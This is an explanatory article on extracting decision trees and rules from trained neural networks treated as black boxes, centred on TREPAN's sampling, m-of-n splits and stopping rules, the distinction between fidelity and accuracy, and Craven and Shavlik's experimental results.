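# Extracting rules from a neural network treated as a black box: TREPAN, RxREN, HYPINV and related methods

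## What does it mean to extract rules from a network without looking inside?

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into a form that a person can read, usually a list of if-then rules or a decision tree. The field dates from the late 1980s. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found that activity surged in the 1990s, then declined, and revived in recent years as interest in interpreting neural networks returned.

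Pedagogical methods extract rules using only the relation between a network's inputs and its outputs. TREPAN, RxREN and HYPINV are the best-known examples. Some other extraction methods look inside the network and describe its units one by one.

### The network as a function

A classifier is a function f: D → L from the set D of possible inputs to the set L of classes. Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of classifying handwritten digits, where the input is an image of 784 pixel values and the output is one of the ten digits.

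A feedforward network computes this function layer by layer. Each unit after the input layer takes the outputs a₁, a₂, … of the units that feed it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant θ, the unit's bias:

net = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + θ

The unit then passes this sum through a transfer function, often the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Units between the input and output layers are called hidden units. A decision procedure turns the output numbers into a class, for instance by picking the class whose output unit has the largest value. Extracted rules describe the network together with this decision procedure.

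A network's weights are enough to repeat its whole calculation, but they explain very little to a reader. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives several reasons. A typical network of the time already had hundreds or thousands of parameters. The inputs also interact, so raising one input can push the answer towards a class in some cases and away from it in others, and a reader can't describe the effect of any input separately from the rest. The hidden units help little, because a concept that is meaningful to a doctor or an engineer is often spread over many units, and each unit plays a part in many concepts.

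Craven argues that on some problems neural networks predict better than methods that produce readable models, such as learning a decision tree directly from the data. For those problems, it makes sense to train a network first and translate it afterwards. Craven defines the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description of what the network has learned "that is comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". These two requirements conflict, since a complete printout of the weights captures the network's behavior exactly but is unreadable, while a single short rule is readable but probably wrong about much of what the network does.

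Craven adds two practical requirements. A method should scale to large networks with many inputs, and it should work without special training regimes or restrictions on the network's architecture. Pedagogical methods have an advantage on the second requirement because they don't examine the architecture.

### What the rules look like

Craven illustrates the task with a network small enough to check by hand. It has five true-or-false inputs, x₁ to x₅, one output unit and no hidden units. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, the network's answer is "true" exactly when

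6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0.

Three if-then rules describe this network completely. Its output is "true" if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all true; if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false; or if x₁ and x₃ are true and x₅ is false. In every other case the output is "false".

The second rule is correct because when x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, the sum before counting x₃ and x₄ is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. Those two inputs can add from 0 to 4, so the total stays above zero. The rule is also as general as it can be. Without the condition on x₅, the total could fall anywhere between −3 and 5, and the rule would cover some inputs for which the network's answer is "false".

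If-then rules are only one of the forms in use. The same network fits the others too:

| Form | One-line example |
|---|---|
| If-then rule | If x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, then "true" |
| Decision tree | Test x₁; if it is false, answer "false"; if it is true, go on to test x₂, and so on |
| m-of-n test | x₁ is true, and at least 2 of these 3 hold: x₂ is true, x₃ is true, x₅ is false |
| Hyperplane rule | If 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 4x₅ > 9, then "true" |

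The length of the description depends a good deal on its form. A decision tree that looks at one input at a time needs six tests to reproduce this network. A tree that can also use m-of-n tests, which are true when at least m of n listed conditions are met, needs only two tests, x₁ and then the 2-of-3 test.

Hyperplane rules, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues list as "oblique" rules, matter most when inputs are continuous. An ordinary if-then rule compares one input with a threshold, as in "income above 30,000", and such rules divide the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A hyperplane rule uses a linear inequality on several inputs, as in "income minus twice the debt above 10,000". It can follow a slanted boundary that boxes could only approximate with a staircase, but a weighted sum of six or seven quantities is hard for most people to think about.

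Craven's five true-or-false inputs allow only 32 possible cases. Someone with no access to the weights could submit all 32 to the network, record the outputs and recover the three rules exactly. With 30 true-or-false inputs there are over a billion cases, and with continuous inputs there are infinitely many. Pedagogical methods therefore have to work from a sample of queries. Each query submits one case to the trained network to obtain its output, and the network in this role is called the oracle.

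### The 1995 taxonomy

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the field's standard vocabulary. Its taxonomy compares methods on five points: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internals, whether it requires a particular architecture or training regime, the quality of the rules, and how much computation extraction takes. Most later surveys sort methods by the second point, called "translucency".

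Decompositional methods derive rules for individual hidden and output units and then combine them. In another of Craven's examples, the output unit is on whenever any of three hidden units is on. The first hidden unit is on when x₁ and x₂ are true, the second when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, and the third when x₅ is true. Substituting these rules into the output unit's rule gives a rule that doesn't mention the hidden units. The output unit is on if x₁ and x₂ are true, or if x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, or if x₅ is true. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues note, the procedure assumes that each hidden unit is nearly on or nearly off. However, a trained unit with a logistic output can take any value in between.

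Pedagogical methods extract rules without examining the network's hidden units. Zilke describes their access to the network as a function NN() that returns an output for any input and otherwise gives only the number of inputs and outputs. Some of these methods also use the network's training data, for instance as a source of realistic queries.

Eclectic methods lie between the two. They use some internal information but extract rules that link inputs directly to outputs. Such a method might use the weights to find which inputs matter, then learn rules from only those inputs and the network's outputs.

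Craven makes nearly the same distinction, but calls methods that go unit by unit "local" and methods that relate inputs to outputs directly "global". Craven judges that local methods usually take less computation and apply to fewer kinds of network. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) extended the taxonomy to recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next.

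The 1995 survey lists four criteria for the quality of rules. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the rules give the true answer. Fidelity is the share on which they give the same answer as the network. Consistency means that networks from different training sessions yield rules that classify new cases the same way. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rules, and in practice researchers measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in each. Zilke reports objections that size is too crude a measure of understanding, but uses it because almost everyone else does, which keeps the results comparable.

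### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the number that papers on pedagogical methods lean on most, and it is easy to confuse with accuracy. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines both by formula. Let X be a set of test inputs, N(x) the network's answer for input x, R(x) the answer from the rules, and h(x) the true answer. Then

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

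with x drawn from X in both cases. The true answers play no part in the first formula, and the network plays no part in the second.

Suppose a network classifies ten patients as sick or well and gets patients 5, 6 and 7 wrong. Two rule sets, A and B, come from this network.

| Patient | Truth | Network | Rules A | Rules B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sick | sick | sick | sick |
| 2 | sick | sick | sick | sick |
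| 3 | sick | sick | sick | sick |
| 4 | sick | sick | well | sick |
| 5 | sick | well | well | sick |
| 6 | well | sick | sick | well |
| 7 | well | sick | sick | well |
| 8 | well | well | well | well |
| 9 | well | well | well | well |
| 10 | well | well | well | sick |

Rules A differ from the network only on patient 4, so their fidelity is 9/10. They repeat the network's three mistakes and add one more, so their accuracy is 6/10. Rules B are wrong only about patient 10, which gives them an accuracy of 9/10, but their fidelity is 6/10 because they differ from the network on patients 5, 6, 7 and 10.

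These gaps are as large as possible given these numbers. The rules can be wrong only where the network is wrong or where they disagree with it, so their error rate is at most the sum of the network's error rate and the rate of disagreement. It is at least the difference between those two rates. Rules A reach the upper limit, 3/10 + 1/10, and rules B reach the lower limit, 4/10 − 3/10. Rules with perfect fidelity therefore have exactly the network's accuracy, and fidelity and accuracy can differ greatly only if the network makes a fair number of mistakes.

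The second pattern occurs in practice. Zhou cites several groups who found that extracted rules classified new cases better than the network they came from. Whenever rules correct one of the network's errors, they gain accuracy and lose fidelity, so Zhou concludes that in many cases no method can maximize both. Which measure matters more depends on the purpose. Zhou would drop fidelity from the criteria when someone wants a readable classifier to replace the network, and accuracy when someone wants to know how the network behaves. A clinic choosing a diagnostic aid should therefore prefer rules B. An auditor checking how the installed network classifies patients 5, 6 and 7 needs rules A, because rules B don't show the network's errors on those patients.

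Pedagogical extraction is usually used to audit a network, so researchers mostly report fidelity, which is how often the rules' predictions match the network's. High fidelity may not mean that the rules explain the network.

### What comes back from a query

"Black box" leaves open how much the oracle returns, and methods differ in what they need. Take Craven's five-input network again, with a logistic output unit, and submit the case in which x₁ and x₂ are true and the rest are false. The weighted sum is 1. Four levels of access give four different amounts of information about this one case:

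1. With class labels only, the reply is "true".
2. With numerical scores, the reply is 0.73, which also shows how far the case lies above the cut-off of 0.5.
3. With gradients with respect to the inputs, the reply includes how fast the score would change as each input changes: about 1.18 for x₁, 0.79 for x₂ and x₃, 0 for x₄ and −0.79 for x₅.
4. With the weights themselves, there is no need for a reply. The numbers 6, 4, 4, 0, −4 and −9 are all there, and the label, score and gradients follow from them.

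Each level includes the ones above it in the list, but some add more than others. Someone who has scores can estimate a gradient by changing one input slightly, submitting the case again and dividing the change in the score by the change in the input. This takes one extra query per input and requires an oracle that accepts in-between values. The method fails with labels alone, because a small change in an input almost never changes the label.

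Writers on access to AI systems disagree about what counts as black-box access. *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning models, counts an oracle as black-box whether it returns only the top label or a confidence for every label. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) both put output probabilities under "grey-box" access, and gradients and weights under "white-box" access. So a claim that a method works on a black box means little unless the reader knows which of the four levels of access the method uses.

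TREPAN and RxREN need only the class labels that a network outputs. TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), queries the network and grows a decision tree from the labels it returns. RxREN ignores one input at a time, discards the inputs that make little difference, and builds rules from the value ranges of the rest. HYPINV, described in *Neural network explanation using inversion* (Saad and Wunsch, 2006), uses network inversion, which searches for inputs that make the network produce a chosen output. It extracts hyperplane rules to describe the decision boundary, where the network's output switches from one class to another. Saad and Wunsch class HYPINV as pedagogical, but one of its search techniques is gradient descent, and it is debatable whether a method that uses it still treats the network as a black box.

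## How does TREPAN build a decision tree by querying a network?

Programs that learn decision trees from data, such as the widely used C4.5 and CART, work from the top down. They pick the test that best separates the classes in the whole training set, divide the examples by the outcome, and repeat the process on each part. Each split leaves fewer examples for choosing the next test. In one of Craven and Shavlik's data sets, which has 303 heart patients, four even splits would leave about 19 patients at each node, and a test that separates 19 patients well may do so by chance.

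A trained network removes this shortage. TREPAN's tree has to describe the network rather than the patients, so an invented patient labeled by the network is as good an example as a real one, and the network can label any number of them. If a node has fewer than a minimum number of examples, S_min, TREPAN makes up the difference with invented ones before choosing the node's test. S_min was 1,000 in the 1995 experiments and 10,000 in Craven's thesis a year later.

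Before TREPAN's forerunner, extraction methods mostly searched through possible rules and checked each one against the network. Each true-or-false input can appear in an if-then condition as true, appear as false or be absent, so n inputs give 3ⁿ possible conditions, or about 200 trillion for 30 inputs. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) introduced the forerunner, which treated extraction as a learning problem instead and learned if-then and m-of-n rules from training examples and queries.

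The 1994 method relied on subset queries, which test whether the network gives the same class to every input in a region. Trying inputs one at a time can't settle this if the region is infinite. The available methods for multi-layer networks traced ranges of activation through the hidden units, which requires the weights. TREPAN needs only membership queries, which request the class of a single input, and almost any classifier can answer those. Craven also moved from rules to trees because inputs that no rule covers become harder to find as the rule set grows, whereas a tree classifies every input from its first node onwards. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) credits TREPAN as the first algorithm to extract a decision tree from a network in this way.

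### Relabelling the data and modelling the inputs

TREPAN starts by running every training example through the network and replacing its true class with the network's answer, mistakes included.

TREPAN then generates new inputs that resemble the real ones. It models each feature separately by estimating its marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in the training data. For a feature with a few distinct values, TREPAN counts frequencies. For example, if 30% of the training patients smoke, each generated patient smokes with probability 0.3.

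For a continuous feature TREPAN uses a kernel density estimate, which places a narrow bell curve over every value in the training data and averages the curves:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/(σ√(2π))) e^(−(x − μⱼ)²/(2σ²))

Here m is the number of training examples and μⱼ is the feature's value in the j-th example. One can draw from this distribution by picking a training value at random and adding a small, normally distributed error. Craven's thesis sets the width σ to 1/√m, so it is 0.1 with 100 examples and 0.01 with 10,000. The width doesn't depend on the feature's scale, so the inputs should presumably already be on comparable scales. An error of 0.1 hardly changes an age in years, but it is twice the whole range of a measurement that runs from 0 to 0.05.

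TREPAN draws inputs that imitate the training data, rather than drawing evenly from the whole input space. Craven chose this because a small tree usually can't match the network everywhere, so it should match best where real cases occur. The imitation is rough because TREPAN draws each feature's value independently, which can combine values that never occur together.

The thesis adds a partial remedy, in which TREPAN re-estimates the distributions at each new node from only the training examples that reach it. It adopts the new estimates if they differ significantly, by a statistical test, from those used higher in the tree. For example, if the tree has already split on sex, TREPAN can then generate women's heights from the height distribution of the women in the training data. In Craven's tests, this made almost no difference to fidelity.

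### Drawing an input that reaches a given node

An example is useful at a node only if it would reach that node, so the tests on the path from the root constrain every new input. In the 1995 paper, TREPAN passes these constraints to the oracle, which fills in the rest of the input at random and labels it. In the thesis, TREPAN completes the input itself and the network only labels it, but the calculation is the same.

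Constraints on single features are easy to satisfy. If the path requires an age above 60, TREPAN draws ages from the part of the distribution above 60. An m-of-n test is harder because there are several ways to pass it. TREPAN picks conditions at random, favouring those that were already more likely to hold, and makes them true until m of them hold. To send an input down the "no" branch, it makes n − m + 1 of the conditions false.

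In Craven's two-feature example, x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and x₂ is true half the time. The path to the node requires x₁ > 0.4 and at least one of two other conditions, x₁ < 0.6 or x₂ true.

1. The first constraint restricts x₁ to the range from 0.4 to 1.
2. Within that range x₁ < 0.6 has probability 1/3, while x₂ is true with probability 1/2.
3. TREPAN has to pick one of the two conditions, and it does so in proportion to these numbers. It picks x₁ < 0.6 with probability 2/5 and x₂ with probability 3/5.
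4. Suppose it picks x₂. It sets x₂ to true and draws x₁ freely from the range between 0.4 and 1, getting 0.65, say.

Craven describes the result as a draw from the features' joint distribution given the constraints. That isn't quite right. In this example both conditions hold in 2/5 of the inputs that the procedure produces. Someone who drew x₁ and x₂ freely and threw away every pair that failed the constraints would find both conditions holding in only 1/4 of the remaining pairs. Inputs that meet both conditions turn up too often because either choice in step 3 can lead to them. Discarding failed draws would give the correct proportions, at the price of many wasted draws when few inputs reach the node. (The waste would be in random numbers and not in queries, since TREPAN can check the constraints before it submits anything to the network.)

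### Choosing a split

With at least S_min labelled examples at the node, TREPAN looks for the test that best separates the network's classes. The measure comes from information theory. For a set S of examples in which a share pⱼ belongs to class j,

info(S) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

With two classes this equals 1 for an even mix and 0 when every example has the same class. A test T divides S into S₁ and S₂, and its information gain is the amount by which the division lowers this quantity on average:

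gain(T) = info(S) − (|S₁|/|S|) info(S₁) − (|S₂|/|S|) info(S₂)

The 1995 paper uses the gain ratio, which divides the gain by

−(|S₁|/|S|) log₂(|S₁|/|S|) − (|S₂|/|S|) log₂(|S₂|/|S|)

This divisor grows with the number of branches, to stop tests with many outcomes from looking better than they are. All of TREPAN's tests have two outcomes, so Craven's thesis drops the divisor and uses plain information gain.

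The first candidates are tests on one feature. A true-or-false feature gives one test, and a feature with several values gives one for each value, such as "is the colour red?". For a continuous feature, TREPAN sorts the values in the training examples at the node and considers thresholds halfway between neighbouring values. It keeps only the thresholds that fall between examples of different classes, because Fayyad and Irani proved in 1992 that the best threshold always lies at such a point.

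### Growing the split into an m-of-n test

The best single-feature test becomes the seed for an m-of-n test. TREPAN borrows its search from ID2-of-3, an earlier tree learner by Murphy and Pazzani, and extends the test one condition at a time with two operators:

- Add a condition and keep m the same. For example, 2-of-{a, b} becomes 2-of-{a, b, c}.
- Add a condition and raise m by one. For example, 2-of-{a, b} becomes 3-of-{a, b, c}.

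The first operator makes the test easier to pass and the second makes it harder. In the 1995 version, TREPAN applies whichever change raises the gain ratio most, and stops when no change raises it. This is hill climbing, and it can get stuck at a test that no single change improves, even if two changes together would. The thesis version keeps the two best tests at each stage, so it can continue from the second-best test when no change improves the best one.

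A search over so many combinations can also find tests that fit the sample by chance. The version of TREPAN in the thesis therefore accepts a change only if a χ² test shows that the new test divides the examples significantly differently from the old one. At the end, it tries deleting each condition and leaves out any that contributes nothing.

M-of-n tests keep the tree small, but finding them takes a lot of computation. In Craven's analysis, the worst-case computation needed to expand a node grows with the cube of the number of features, but only linearly when TREPAN uses just single-feature tests. *A Survey of Neural Trees* also considers m-of-n tests an obstacle in problems with many features. It cites a later method by Dancey and colleagues that keeps TREPAN's sampling but grows an ordinary CART tree.

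TREPAN also prevents a feature from appearing in more than one m-of-n test on the same path from root to leaf. This makes it easier to draw inputs that meet all the requirements on a path. Suppose a path requires at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ to be true, and at most one of x₁, x₂ and x₄. Making x₁ and x₂ true would satisfy the first requirement but violate the second. Making only x₁ and x₃ true satisfies both, but finding a solution in general is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. When the tests share no features, TREPAN can satisfy them one at a time.

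Craven adds that the restriction makes trees easier to read, since a reader doesn't have to work out how overlapping tests interact. Tests on a single feature are exempt. For example, the root of one heart-disease tree in the thesis tests whether at least 4 of 10 conditions hold, including a normal result on an exercise test. If fewer than 4 hold, the next node tests that result on its own.

### Which node to expand next

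C4.5 and CART finish one branch before they start on another. For them the order makes little difference, because they decide when to stop by looking at each node separately. TREPAN works under a limit on the total size of the tree, so it has to spend its nodes where they will do most good. It keeps the unfinished nodes in a queue and always expands the one with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

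where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree, with n left as a leaf, agrees with the network.

If node A has reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.9, its score, reach × (1 − fidelity), is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If node B has reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.5, its score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Out of 1,000 inputs, 40 would reach A and get a label that differs from the network's, compared with 50 at B. TREPAN therefore expands B first, even though four times as many inputs reach A.

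f(n) is the share of all inputs that the tree currently gets wrong at node n. The tree's fidelity can rise by at most this amount if the tree is grown further below that node. A single split may raise it much less, and the formula doesn't predict by how much. In practice, the order in which nodes are expanded seems to matter little for fidelity. When Craven made TREPAN grow its trees one level at a time, fidelity stayed about the same, and the main benefit of best-first growth was that a user could stop at any number of nodes.

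### When to stop

TREPAN turns a node into a leaf when the network very probably gives nearly all the inputs reaching that node the same class. It keeps querying the network until the probability that the majority class covers less than 1 − ε of these inputs is below δ. In the 1995 experiments, ε and δ were both 0.05, so the aim was 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs shared one class.

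A short calculation shows how many queries this takes if every answer is the same. Suppose that the majority class really covers less than 95% of the inputs at the node. Then each random draw has a probability below 0.95 of landing in that class, and the probability that 59 independent draws all do so is below

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

This is just under 0.05. With 58 draws the figure is 0.051, so 59 is the smallest number that works.

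TREPAN doesn't use this exact calculation. Craven and Shavlik compute a standard confidence interval for a proportion, and the thesis gives the formula. When all n draws agree, the lower end of the interval simplifies to 1/(1 + z²/n), where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. Setting this equal to 1 − ε gives

n = z²(1 − ε)/ε

For ε = δ = 0.05, z is 1.645 and n is 51.4, so TREPAN requires 52 draws. The interval is an approximation, and 52 draws are slightly too few, since 0.95⁵² is about 0.07, which is above δ. With δ = 0.01, the stricter level in the thesis, and ε still at 0.05, the approximation gives 103 draws, more than the 90 that the exact calculation requires.

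A leaf can pass the test even if the network puts a minority of its inputs in a different class. If that minority is 2% of the inputs, 59 draws will miss all of them about 30% of the time.

The thesis version is much stricter than these figures suggest. Under this test, a node becomes a leaf only if all its labels are the same, and TREPAN applies the test only after the node has its minimum sample. With that minimum set at 10,000, a node fails this test if even one label in 10,000 differs from the rest.

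The test also covers only one node at a time, so building a tree with many leaves means running it many times, with some risk of error each time. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) point out that practical tree extractors offer no theoretical guarantee of fidelity for the whole tree. Their method, TREPAC, uses the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning to provide one.

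The basic idea extends the calculation above to an algorithm that chooses its tree from many candidates. With a million candidates, the number of draws m must satisfy 1,000,000 × 0.95ᵐ < 0.05, which takes 328 draws. Any candidate that agrees with the network on all 328 then has a fidelity of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Ozaki and colleagues also consider trees that disagree with the network on a few of the sampled inputs. But the draws must come from the same distribution that defines the fidelity, and Craven acknowledges that TREPAN's estimated distributions don't meet this condition for real data.

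Many nodes never become pure, so TREPAN also needs a limit on size. The user sets a maximum number of internal nodes, which was 15 in the 1995 paper and 31 in the thesis. TREPAN adds one internal node at a time, so each run produces a series of progressively larger trees. In the thesis, TREPAN sets aside a tenth of the training data, measures each tree's fidelity on it, and returns the one with the highest fidelity. Finally, if all the leaves of a subtree have the same class, TREPAN replaces the subtree with a single leaf.

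TREPAN stops growing its tree early, whereas C4.5 and CART grow a tree that is too large and then cut it back. The usual reason for cutting back is that a test may look useless until further tests are added below it, and stopping early would miss such tests. Craven kept early stopping because users want small trees and because the problem didn't seem to arise in practice. Craven suggests that m-of-n tests are less prone to it than tests on one feature.

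### A small tree grown by hand

Suppose a lender's network takes four yes-or-no facts about an applicant: a high income, home ownership, a clean payment record and a request for a large loan. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, it approves the application when

3 × income + 2 × home + 2 × record − loan > 3.5

TREPAN has no access to this formula. The example has only 16 possible applicants so that the fractions are exact. In practice, one would submit all 16 to the network. The example assumes that the training set contains 200 applicants and that each fact is true of half of them, independently of the others. It also assumes that the samples match these proportions exactly, which leaves out the sampling error described earlier. S_min is 1,000.

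At the root TREPAN labels the 200 training applicants and draws 800 more. The network approves 7 of the 16 possible applicants. These are the tests that matter in the search:

| Test | Approved when it holds | Approved when it fails | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loan | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.01 |
| Owns home (or clean record) | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.11 |
| High income | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.31 |
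| 2-of-{income, home} | 4 of 4 | 3 of 12 | 0.47 |
| 2-of-{income, home, record} | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.72 |
| 3-of-{income, home, record, no large loan} | 5 of 5 | 2 of 11 | 0.58 |

High income is the best single test and becomes the seed. The second operator turns it into 2-of-{income, home}, and the first operator then adds the payment record. No further change raises the score, so the search stops at 2-of-{income, home, record}. The last row shows the best four-condition test, which scores lower.

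For the "no" branch, TREPAN draws applicants for whom at least two of the three conditions are false. The network refuses all of them, so after 59 draws (or 52 by TREPAN's own formula) the branch becomes a leaf labeled "refuse". On the "yes" branch, the network approves 7 of the 8 possible applicants. TREPAN labels this node "approve" for now and puts it in the queue with a score of 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. A tree with only this one test already has a fidelity of 15/16.

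About 100 of the training applicants reach the "yes" node, so TREPAN draws 900 more. The only applicants still misclassified are those who own a home and have a clean record, but lack a high income and want a large loan. The test "high income or no large loan" would separate them from everyone else at the node. TREPAN can't use it, because it is a 1-of-2 test and income already appears in the m-of-n test at the root. The best permitted choice is income alone, with a gain ratio of 0.36 against 0.14 for loan size. Everyone at this node with a high income gets approval, so that branch becomes a leaf.

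The applicants without a high income make up 1/8 of the total, and the network approves half of them. Only about 25 training applicants are left here, and an ordinary tree learner would have to choose its test from those 25. TREPAN draws 975 more and splits on loan size, which gives two pure leaves. The finished tree has three tests:

1. Do at least two of these hold: high income, owns a home, clean record? If not, refuse.
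2. If so, is the income high? If it is, approve.
3. If it isn't, is the loan large? If it is, refuse, and otherwise approve.

The tree matches the network on all 16 applicants. It would have needed only two tests without the restriction on repeated features. Adding the second test didn't raise fidelity, because the one kind of applicant the tree got wrong moved down to the next node. Fidelity improved when TREPAN added the third test.

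This result depends on large loans being common. If only one applicant in ten asked for a large loan, the exception would make up 2.5% of the inputs at the "yes" node below the root. A purity test using 59 draws would then find only approvals about 22% of the time, and TREPAN would make the node a leaf. The tree would contain only the first test, with no test of loan size, yet its fidelity would still be 98.75%.

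## How faithful were TREPAN's trees to their networks?

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN in 1995 on four two-class problems. One used 13 features to identify which of 303 patients had heart disease, and another used 15 features of voting records to identify the party of each of 435 members of the US Congress. The other two used DNA from the bacterium E. coli. One was to pick out promoters, the stretches where a cell starts to read a gene, from 468 sequences with 57 features. The other was to recognise the parts that code for protein in 20,000 sequences with 64 features.

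The networks had either no hidden layer or one with up to 40 units. TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before each split, and its trees could have at most 15 internal nodes. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3 directly on the true classes. TREPAN borrows its m-of-n search from ID2-of-3. They used ten-fold cross-validation for every data set except protein coding, which had four folds. The figures are percentages, averaged over the test sets.

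| Data set | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Voting | 95.9 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 |
| Protein coding | 92.4 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Promoters | 85.7 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 |

The networks were the most accurate on all four problems, and TREPAN's trees came second. The networks' lead over C4.5 and ID2-of-3 was statistically significant at the 5% level on every problem, and TREPAN's lead over them was significant on all but the promoters problem.

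The fidelity column has no baseline. A tree trained directly on the patients would also agree with the network on many of them, because both are often right, but Craven and Shavlik don't report how often C4.5's trees did so. The accuracies still give an upper limit on that agreement. On heart disease, C4.5 is wrong 29.0% of the time and the network 15.5%, so the two must disagree on at least 13.5% of patients, and C4.5's fidelity can't exceed 86.5%. The same calculation gives ID2-of-3 at most 90.1%. TREPAN's 94.1% is above both limits, so its trees matched these networks better than those of C4.5 or ID2-of-3.

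On the other three problems, C4.5's limit is 93.8% for promoters, 96.2% for protein coding and 97.0% for voting, each above TREPAN's score. C4.5 would reach its limit only if it repeated every one of the network's mistakes, which is unlikely. But we can't tell from the published figures whether TREPAN's trees were more faithful than ordinary ones on these problems.

### Why the promoter tree was more accurate than faithful

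The promoter trees gave the true answer 87.6% of the time but the network's answer only 85.7% of the time, even though they learned from the network's answers. The table's figures are enough to explain the difference.

The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the sequences. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The network was right 3.0 percentage points more often overall, so it must have been right on 8.65% of the sequences where the tree was wrong, and the tree on 5.65% where the network was wrong. The rest follows by subtraction:

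| Share of promoter test cases | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 81.95% | 8.65% |
| Network wrong | 5.65% | 3.75% |

Accuracy is the sum of the "tree right" column. Fidelity is the sum of the cells where the tree and the network are both right or both wrong. Accuracy is higher than fidelity because the tree corrected more of the network's mistakes (5.65%) than it repeated (3.75%).

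The promoter trees therefore repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives about 58% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. Someone who read the promoter tree to find the network's errors would miss most of them, even though overall fidelity is 85.7%. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a later method for extracting rule lists, separately reports fidelity on the test cases that the network gets wrong. Craven and Shavlik report only overall fidelity.

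### Two ways to count the size of a tree

Craven and Shavlik measured the size of a tree both by its number of internal nodes and by its number of symbols. A test on one feature counts as one symbol, and an m-of-n test counts as n.

| Data set | C4.5 nodes / symbols | ID2-of-3 nodes / symbols | TREPAN nodes / symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 / 17.5 | 15.7 / 48.8 | 11.8 / 20.8 |
| Promoters | 11.2 / 11.2 | 12.6 / 47.5 | 9.2 / 23.8 |
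| Protein coding | 155.0 / 155.0 | 66.0 / 455.3 | 10.0 / 36.0 |
| Voting | 20.1 / 20.1 | 19.2 / 77.3 | 11.2 / 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees have the fewest nodes on all four problems. C4.5's trees have fewer symbols than TREPAN's on three of them, though only slightly fewer on voting. C4.5 puts one condition in each node, so its two counts are always equal. TREPAN's nodes hold between 1.8 and 3.6 conditions on average, so counting nodes leaves out much of what a person has to read.

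Counting symbols is also flawed because it ignores the work of combining conditions. A test for at least 4 of 10 conditions counts as ten symbols, but 210 different sets of four conditions can satisfy it. TREPAN had a limit of 15 nodes and C4.5 had none, which accounts for some of the difference in node counts. TREPAN clearly beat C4.5 only on protein coding, where its trees were more accurate and used less than a quarter of the symbols.

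### The larger tests in Craven's thesis

A year later, Craven repeated the experiments on the four problems with at least 10,000 examples per split and up to 31 internal nodes, and added two harder problems. NETtalk has 5,438 examples, and the task is to predict which of five stress levels applies in the pronunciation of English words. The telephone problem is to diagnose faults in local lines, with three possible answers. Here TREPAN had to describe the combined vote of twenty networks, which together had more than 10,000 weights and biases on average.

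| Data set | Fidelity in 1995 (%) | Fidelity in the thesis (%) | Nodes in the thesis | Conditions in the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1 | 96.0 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Promoters | 85.7 | 89.1 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Protein coding | 92.4 | 94.1 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Voting | 95.9 | 96.8 | 11.5 | 29.7 |
| NETtalk | – | 91.0 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Telephone | – | 89.3 | 9.5 | 26.3 |

Fidelity rose on all four of the old problems, but the larger samples may not be the only reason, because Craven had also changed the search for m-of-n tests. TREPAN's promoter trees grew from 23.8 conditions to 105.5 for a gain of only 3.4 points. C4.5's promoter trees had just seven tests, and TREPAN's advantage in accuracy over them, 87.4% against 85.0%, was again not significant.

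TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of C4.5 and an improved ID2-of-3 on five of the six problems, and significantly more accurate than both on three (protein coding, heart disease and telephone). On NETtalk, the improved ID2-of-3's trees were significantly more accurate than TREPAN's, but about five times as large. TREPAN's trees were significantly less accurate than the networks on protein coding, NETtalk and telephone, so some of the networks' advantage was lost even at a fidelity of 94%.

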